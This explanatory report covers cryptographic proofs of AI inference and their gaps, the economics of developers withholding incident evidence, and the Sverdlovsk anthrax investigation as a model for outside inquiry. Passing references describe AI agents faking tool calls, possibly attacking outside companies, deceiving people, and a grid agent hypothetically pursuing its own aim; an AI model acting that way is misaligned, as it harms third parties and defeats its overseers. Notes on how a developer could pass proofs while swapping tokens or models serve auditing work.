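A cryptographic proof of inference (running a trained model) is meant to convince people who cannot see the model. The developer first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. *Sable* (2026), which presents one such system, writes the claim to be proved as *y = F(W, x, r)*, meaning that the output *y* comes from applying a defined calculation *F* to the committed weights *W*, the prompt *x* and random numbers *r* that the developer did not choose. Anyone can check the proof later, and its guarantee depends on cryptographic assumptions instead of trust in the developer or a chip maker.

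Computing time has been the main obstacle to cryptographic proofs of inference. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, which took 388 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 seconds to check it. The paper's own method takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the whole calculation, then reveals a small part of it. It is faster because it replaces cryptographic assumptions with what the paper calls "separability assumptions", so it offers a different kind of guarantee.

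In early November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that it built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta with about 400 billion parameters, of which roughly 17 billion are active for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the costs:

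- Preparing the commitment takes about 39 minutes per model and covers roughly 16 million requests.
- One H100 chip can process about 110 tokens per second.
- A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up almost 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds.
- Overall, FlashProve needed about 72 times as much GPU time as a standard serving program, and about 94 times at the heaviest load.

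Checking these proofs therefore takes few enough resources for a journalist or a small regulator to do it, while the developer does nearly all the work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the proofs could help auditors and regulators and "contribute to a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements". FAR.AI notes that developers could also benefit, because the proofs could reveal an insider who tampers with a deployed model.

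### What a FlashProve proof leaves to trust

FlashProve's claim applies to a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. Commercial systems normally use floating-point numbers, which they round as they go. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that the team compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number version, and none matched that version's first choice at every token. FlashProve's looser setting accepts some differences, but passing it does not prove how the model generated the text.

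This is a serious limitation after an incident, because the developer could not produce an exact proof for an existing transcript unless it was already serving the whole-number version. Ticong notes that Anthropic has announced no plan to use FlashProve in its commercial services and describes the code as unmaintained research software.

The proof also covers only the tokens that someone chose to check. The checker must get the commitment from a trusted source, because otherwise a developer could commit to the wrong model and then prove, correctly, that its replies came from that model. Song cites an attack by Gong, Liu and Li in which a nominally large model contains weights that contribute almost nothing to its output. A valid proof would not expose this if outsiders knew only the model's design.

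Anthropic's team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to verify the method's security properties. But the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code match exactly. Help Net Security reports that the fast checker agreed with the slower Lean version on every test proof. The program that creates the proofs has no such formal backing. This matters more for secrecy than for trust in the results, because a faulty proving program could leak information about the weights, while a sound checker should reject a false proof however the developer made it.

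### Proving what a commercial server really ran

Song's system tries to make proofs compatible with commercial software. The server runs normally while a separate process records its calculations. The developer then commits to the record and proves that randomly chosen parts are correct within a tolerance for rounding. The commitment also covers hidden prompts and the rule for choosing words, so the developer could prove which hidden prompts it used without publishing them.

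The resulting claim is only that the developer has a record of a calculation that produced this reply, and that the shares of bad calculation and of tokens that break the rule are both below published limits. Each limit is 50% by default, so a developer could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass.

Random checks work well against larger violations. The system runs 105 checks on each of three parts of the record, or 315 in all. If half of a record is bad, a single check misses the problem half the time, and the chance that 105 independent checks all miss it is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. A dishonest developer could keep generating new proofs until one passed, so Song allows for up to 2⁶⁴ attempts. Even then, the chance that any attempt succeeds is about 1 in 2⁴¹.

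These defaults suit a customer who suspects a provider has secretly switched to a cheaper model. They are much less useful in an accident investigation, where changing "simulator" to "substation" could reverse the conclusion. Reducing the limits to 10% would require 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times as much work, and would still allow that change in a long reply.

The system has also produced full proofs only for small models. In Song's test on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, a proof took about 570 seconds, roughly 103 times as long as generating the reply. The system also worked on a 4-billion-parameter model, but with far fewer checks, and a test on a 30-billion-parameter model covered only one component. Because proofs take so long, Song suggests proving a random 1% of replies. This might deter a provider from cheating routinely, but a reply that caused a blackout would probably not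 be among those proved.

### The difficulty with agents

An agent's transcript contains tool results as well as model text, and Song explicitly excludes the truth of outside tool results from what the system proves. Any proof of inference that treats those results as input has the same limitation. For the faked tool calls at OpenAI, such a proof could have shown that the model wrote its next message after receiving a particular result, but investigators would have needed another record to discover that the result was false.

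Agents' transcripts are also far longer than the inputs in these tests. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that a system from the startup Attestable is limited to 16,000 tokens, which the company calls temporary. FlashProve's main test used a window of 1,024 tokens. If FlashProve could keep up its speed of 110 tokens per second, one chip would need about 25 hours for a transcript of 10 million tokens, and 100 chips would need about two weeks for 1,300 such transcripts.

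OpenAI was already using about 7,000 chips to review its agents' records, so computing power alone would not make this impossible. But the estimate is optimistic, because longer inputs require more work per token and OpenAI's models may be larger. Investigators could avoid most of the computation by asking for proofs of only the disputed steps. The developer would have to commit to the complete transcript and the model before learning which steps investigators would choose. Otherwise, it could prepare a clean version of those steps.

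## What outsiders should infer when evidence is withheld

Until developers routinely keep logs and proofs of this kind, outsiders will have to judge incidents from incomplete reports. A gap in a report can itself be evidence. How strong that evidence is depends on whether the developer had the missing material, what drawbacks publishing it would have had, and how often a developer with nothing to hide would also have withheld it.

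### Why silence should reveal the worst

Economists developed the theory for sellers and buyers. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist selling boxes that hold up to 100 apples. Buyers can't see inside, but they know the seller has counted. The seller may keep quiet or be vague but can't lie. If a box has no label, a buyer should assume it is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

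The same argument applies to an AI incident if the public knows that the developer has the transcript. Suppose the evidence has a value between 0 (the developer is entirely to blame) and 1 (the developer is cleared), with all values equally likely. If every developer stayed silent, the public would assume the average, 0.5, so any developer with evidence above 0.5 would gain by publishing. Only developers below 0.5 would then stay silent, so the public would lower its estimate for them to 0.25, and those above 0.25 would publish too. This continues until the public assumes that a silent developer has the worst possible evidence.

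Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. He points out that his argument needs the strong assumption that buyers can verify each fact and also the statement "I have reported everything I know."

If these conditions held, a law requiring disclosure would add nothing to a law against lying. But they rarely hold after an AI incident, because outsiders often don't know which records exist, and publishing the records can reveal trade secrets or help attackers.

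Grossman also considers claims that buyers cannot verify. A seller can instead offer a warranty against something buyers will be able to observe, such as a breakdown, and buyers should suspect a seller who offers less than full cover. A developer that blames the power company for the blackout could similarly promise to compensate victims if the same model causes another. But Grossman's basic model assumes that buyers can't affect the risk of a breakdown, whereas the power company could cause the next blackout through its own wiring.

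### When the developer may have nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing what the firm earns. In his model, investors don't know whether the manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

Suppose that developers have usable evidence in half of AI incidents and can't prove it when they have none. Out of 1,000 incidents, 500 leave the developer with nothing to publish. In the other 500, the evidence is spread evenly in value from 0 (least favourable to the developer) to 1 (most favourable), and developers publish it only if it is better than what the public will assume from silence. The cut-off settles at about 0.41. Developers then withhold evidence in about 207 incidents, with an average value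 of about 0.21. Evidence in the 500 incidents where they have none would have averaged 0.5, so the silent cases together average about 0.41. A developer with evidence worth exactly the cut-off gains nothing by publishing, and those with weaker evidence do better by staying silent.

If *p* is the chance that a developer has evidence, the cut-off *t* must equal the average value for the silent group:

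*t* = [(1 − *p*)/2 + *pt*²/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*]

The solution is *t* = [√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)] / *p*. The table gives three cases.

| How often developers have evidence | They withhold values below | Share of silent developers who are hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

A rule that made developers keep logs would bring out more damaging evidence even if it did not require them to publish anything, because the public would know the logs existed. A developer that deletes transcripts after 30 days can more easily excuse its silence.

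OpenAI was silent in 2026 for two different kinds of reason, which an outsider could not have told apart at the time. In the week after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI did not mention its role because its staff did not know about it. Its later silence about the German wiki is harder to excuse, because Reuters' sources said that officials had known for weeks.

Inconclusive tests can also make bad results easier to hide. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose product tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, so buyers can't tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one. After the blackout, a developer might re-run its model many times and report only that it had not established a cause. Readers would need to see the results to know whether they were really inconclusive.

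Developers may also stay silent because disclosure is expensive. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) offers a theory of why managers release some information and withhold the rest. Proprietary information is information whose release could change the firm's future earnings, for example by helping a competitor. If everyone knows that the developer has a transcript, but publishing it would cost the developer 0.1 on the scale above, the developer will withhold anything worth less than 0.2. The public would then infer from silence an average value of 0.1, which is what a developer with evidence worth 0.2 would have left after paying the cost. The public should still take silence as a sign of unfavorable evidence, but it can no longer assume that the evidence has the lowest possible value.

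### How people read silence in practice

The theory also assumes that the audience is suspicious enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple game. A sender with private information chose whether to reveal it, and a receiver then decided how to act. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, whereas the basic theory predicts that they would reveal everything.

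The researchers also asked the players what they believed. The amount senders withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, at least without repeated feedback, so withholding bad news was often a sensible choice for the sender.

People can learn that silence usually means bad news if they later find out what was withheld. Players in a repeated game can get this feedback after each round, but someone who reads a few AI incident reports a year may never get it. Still, a game between strangers is an imperfect model of a public dispute, in which journalists and rival companies can point out what a report leaves out.

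A minority of trusting readers is enough to change a developer's decision. In the earlier case, everyone knows that the developer has evidence, and publishing is free. If a quarter of readers then treat silence as average evidence, worth 0.5, and the rest reason correctly, a developer that cares about average opinion can withhold everything below 0.2. If half the readers are trusting, that threshold rises to about 0.33.

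A VoxEU column on the experiment concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". Regulators could require AI incident reports to list the records that the developer has but declined to publish. Readers are more likely to notice a line reading "system prompt: held, not released" than the absence of any mention of a prompt.

### What withholding proves about the blackout

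Outsiders can use Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, to work out how much to infer from a withheld transcript. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before asking for the transcript an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that the grid agent pursued an aim of its own. If it did, the developer would withhold the transcript 90% of the time. If it did not, the developer might still withhold the transcript, to protect customers or because its lawyers always advise it to.

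Imagine 1,000 such blackouts. In 200 of them, the agent had its own aim, and the developer withholds the transcript in 180 of those. If developers in the other 800 cases withhold it 60% of the time, that adds 480 refusals. A refusal then raises the chance that the agent had its own aim from 20% to 180 out of 660, or about 27%. If they withhold it only 10% of the time, that adds 80 refusals, and the chance rises to 180 out of 260, or about 69%.

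The difference comes from the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one explanation divided by its probability under another. The ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, in the first case and 90/10, or 9, in the second. Milgrom calls news neutral if it is equally probable whatever the truth, so a refusal is neutral if innocent developers would refuse as often as guilty ones.

A disclosure rule takes away innocent developers' usual reasons for withholding evidence. If the law required every developer to publish the transcript after a fatal accident, with customers' details removed, most innocent developers would presumably comply. The share of them refusing might fall from 60% to 10%, and a refusal would then be much stronger evidence of fault.

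Some developers with bad evidence would comply too. Dye (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, assumes that firms weigh the costs and benefits of obeying a disclosure duty even when breaking it risks a penalty, so a small fine may not change much. Suppose the rule halves withholding by developers whose agents had their own aims, from 90% to 45%. A refusal then implies a 53% chance of such an aim. That is less than 69%, but the public would have the transcript in 110 of the 200 cases and would not have to guess.

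The starting estimate matters as much as the refusal. If the outsider had started at 2%, a refusal with a likelihood ratio of 9 would raise the probability only to about 16%. Most of the small agent incidents that Wang and colleagues collected involved ordinary hazards, which is a reason not to start too high.

Several refusals can also look like more evidence than they are. Suppose the developer refuses to release five records, and each refusal has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the refusals were independent, they would raise the probability from 20% to about 65%. If the developer has one policy of releasing nothing, all five refusals follow from the same decision, and together they raise the probability only to 27%, as a single refusal would.

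A developer may also withhold a transcript because it would show that staff ignored a warning. That would be a serious failing, but it would not show that the agent had its own aim. OpenAI has not published its prompt for the July test. The models may have disobeyed an instruction not to attack outside companies, or the prompt may have lacked that instruction, which would make OpenAI's staff look careless. Either could embarrass the company, so its refusal to publish the prompt does little to show which is true.

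### How true excerpts can mislead

A developer can also mislead readers with true evidence by choosing which evidence to publish. Milgrom studies a salesman who has many observations about a product and a buyer who can take in only a few. He shows that the salesman may always report the most favourable ones. A sensible buyer knows this and assumes that no unreported observation is better than the worst one reported.

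Suppose a developer has ten transcripts and publishes three, which score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 on the scale from 0 to 1. Their average is 0.88. If the developer chose its best three, the other seven score below 0.80. If those seven are evenly spread between 0 and 0.80, they average 0.40, and all ten average about 0.55. Even though the published transcripts are genuine, a reader who took them as typical would greatly overestimate the average.

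Outsiders can correct for the developer's selection only if they know how many transcripts there were. If the transcripts' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the third best of ten will average about 0.73, and the third best of 1,000 about 0.997. Three excellent transcripts therefore provide almost no evidence if the developer picked them from 1,000.

A random sample of transcripts is much more informative than one the developer chooses. If agents tried to deceive someone in 5% of transcripts, a random sample of 30 would miss every case about 21% of the time, and a random sample of 100 would do so less than 1% of the time. A developer that chose the 30 itself could leave out every case.

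Selective evidence can mislead even when no one intends to deceive. OpenAI's early searches for METR, for example, missed most of the relevant activity. Critics' selections can mislead in the opposite direction, as when a journalist receives 100 messages and prints the three most alarming. Readers should ask how both sides chose their examples.

METR and then OpenAI selected the thirty excerpts of reasoning in METR's August report. The excerpts are good evidence that some agents reasoned in a certain way, but readers have to rely on METR's counts from the larger set to know how many agents did.

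### Trusting someone who saw more

An intermediary such as METR can help even when it isn't allowed to publish what it has seen. Milgrom's argument fails when outsiders cannot tell whether a seller has reported everything. An intermediary that has inspected the records can confirm that a transcript exists without revealing its contents. In Dye's setting, that could raise the public's confidence that the developer has evidence from 50% to 99%, and the developer could then conceal much less by staying silent.

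The intermediary can also assure readers that the redactions hide nothing important, as METR did in August. The value of this assurance depends on how likely the intermediary would be to give it even if the redactions did hide something important. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the redactions hide something that would change the conclusions, and that the intermediary would give its assurance 95% of the time if they did not. If it would also give the assurance 20% of the time when they did, the reader's estimate should fall from 30% to about 8%. If it would do so 90% of the time, perhaps because it hopes to be invited back, the estimate should fall only to about 29%.

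A missing assurance from a strict intermediary is alarming. In the first case, it would raise the reader's estimate from 30% to about 87%. METR gave no such assurance about Anthropic's redactions in November, but it explained why, so readers did not have to guess.

An honest intermediary can still be wrong about records it never received. METR's August assurance covered OpenAI's cuts to the report but could not cover anything missing from the data. Readers also need to know whether the intermediary was free to report a refusal. If its agreement with the developer forbids that, readers can't infer anything from its failure to mention one.

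### Sverdlovsk: testing an official account from outside

Outsiders can sometimes find evidence that the secretive party does not control, which is better than interpreting its silence. In April and May 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed at least 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while US agencies blamed spores that had escaped from a military laboratory in the city.

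In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) describe how they tested the two accounts. The biologist Matthew Meselson had asked for years to send independent scientists. In 1988, two Soviet physicians who had worked on the outbreak came to the United States and reported 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal infections from eating meat. The Americans who later joined the study thought this was plausible but wanted more evidence. The doctors had first-hand knowledge and their account was coherent, but the Soviet side had chosen what to present.

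The team reached the city in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Local medical officials said that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital and public health records. The researchers had to assemble substitutes:

- a government list of 68 dead, compiled from KGB records to compensate their families
- interviews with relatives and friends of 43 people on that list, and with nine survivors or their relatives
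- names and dates on graves in the part of a cemetery set aside for the victims
- pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies
- hospital lists of about 110 patients whom doctors had apparently checked for anthrax

The team knocked on doors to conduct the interviews. Meselson told Brickley, in *Matthew Meselson*, that the team had no idea how families would respond, but "everybody gave them tea and cake."

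The most obvious way for officials to hide deaths was to leave names off the government list, so the team compared it with the other sources. The government list included 41 of the 42 people in the autopsy notes and 46 of the 48 whom the hospital lists recorded as dead. The researchers concluded that it might name most or all of the dead. METR used similar reasoning when it traced random messages back to transcripts to see how many were missing.

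If people had caught anthrax from meat, the victims should have lived where people had bought or eaten it, whereas if spores had blown out of the laboratory, the victims should have been downwind on the same day. The researchers knew where 66 patients lived and worked, and mapped where each had probably been during the daytime in the first week of April. They placed 57 in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from the laboratory to the edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip but worked elsewhere.

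Some apparent exceptions strengthened the case. Nine of the 66 lived and normally worked outside the southern area where most cases occurred. Friends and relatives said five of them had attended army reserve classes that week at a base next to the laboratory. One set of diary notes showed the classes began on Monday, April 2.

The researchers obtained the city airport's weather records from an archive in Colorado. Between the start of the reserve classes and the first recorded illness on April 4, the wind blew along the strip only on April 2. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2% of the readings showed wind from that direction.

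The dead livestock that Soviet officials had cited also fit the laboratory explanation. Anthrax had long been present among animals in the region, so a few dead sheep alone proved little, but the six villages that lost animals lay along the same line, up to 50 kilometres from the laboratory. The earliest animal deaths with a documented diagnosis occurred on April 5, the day after the first person fell ill, although other documents mentioned a sheep slaughtered on March 28.

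One objection was that a leak should have caused far more cases close to the laboratory than further away. The researchers replied that a cloud widens as it travels. In their model, the dose at the centre of the cloud fell by a factor of 40 between 0.3 and 3 kilometres, but the total dose across its width fell by a factor of only four. They could not explain why none of the patients with inhalation anthrax was younger than 24.

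The KGB's confiscation of the records would have been weak evidence of a laboratory leak by itself. A secretive state might have seized them after any epidemic beside a military laboratory, even one caused by contaminated meat. The map of cases and the wind direction were much stronger evidence, because a meat outbreak would have been very unlikely to produce that pattern.

The study established where and when the spores had escaped, but not why. Meselson and colleagues did not know what work the laboratory had been doing, and estimated that it could have released anything from a few milligrams of spores to nearly a gram. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, later told PBS Frontline that the spores had escaped because workers forgot to replace a filter in an exhaust system. According to PBS, Western inspectors had still not been allowed into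 the site.

Outsiders investigating the blackout would probably face the same limit. They could disprove a false timeline using neighbouring grid operators' logs and public maintenance notices, but they would still need the transcript or a well-placed insider to learn what the agent had been trying to do.

### Questions to ask of an incident report

A reader with no special access can still ask:

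1. **Which records existed?** A dated list of logs, transcripts and tests helps to distinguish evidence that the developer withheld from evidence that it never had.
2. **Who chose the evidence, and from how much?** Thirty random transcripts and thirty selected ones support very different conclusions.
3. **Which findings depend on material I can't see?** A report may prove the time of a break-in with public logs but rely on private reasoning for the motive.
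4. **Does the reason for secrecy cover this item?** The risk of helping attackers may justify removing exploit code but not the date of an ignored alert.
5. **Would a developer with nothing to hide have withheld it?** It helps to check what other developers published after similar incidents, and whether this one releases the same kind of record when the contents are favourable.
6. **What would each explanation predict outside the company?** Victims' logs, public websites and power readings may contradict the report.
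7. **Could the outside investigator have objected in public?** An endorsement means little if the agreement allowed no other result.
8. **What has changed since the first account?** A dated correction with reasons shows readers which evidence changed the developer's mind.

Most reports won't contain answers to all of these questions. If a report leaves out the list of records, it makes sense to ask for one before drawing conclusions from any particular gap.

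### When secrecy is not guilt

Treating secrecy as proof of guilt would usually be a mistake in the blackout example, though Sverdlovsk may lead people to do it. When innocent developers withhold the transcript 60% of the time, 480 of the 660 developers that refuse are innocent, so blaming all of them would be wrong in 73% of cases. Even when innocent developers refuse only 10% of the time, blaming every developer that refuses would be wrong in 31% of cases.

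Treating every redaction as evidence of guilt would also give developers bad incentives. An innocent company could clear itself only by publishing its customers' conversations or a working attack. A developer that expected to be condemned whatever it released would have little reason to release anything. It might also keep fewer records, since it could not be blamed for withholding a transcript it never stored.

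A developer's refusal to release evidence can justify action even when it is too weak a sign of guilt to justify blame. Suppose suspending the grid agent elsewhere would do 1 unit of harm, and a second blackout, which would follow if the agent had its own aim, would do 10. Suspending it is then worthwhile if the chance of such an aim is above 10%. At 27%, other power companies should disconnect the agent and a regulator should demand the transcript, even though the developer is probably innocent. US courts are right to be more cautious before they punish anyone, and they generally require proof of intent before they presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them.
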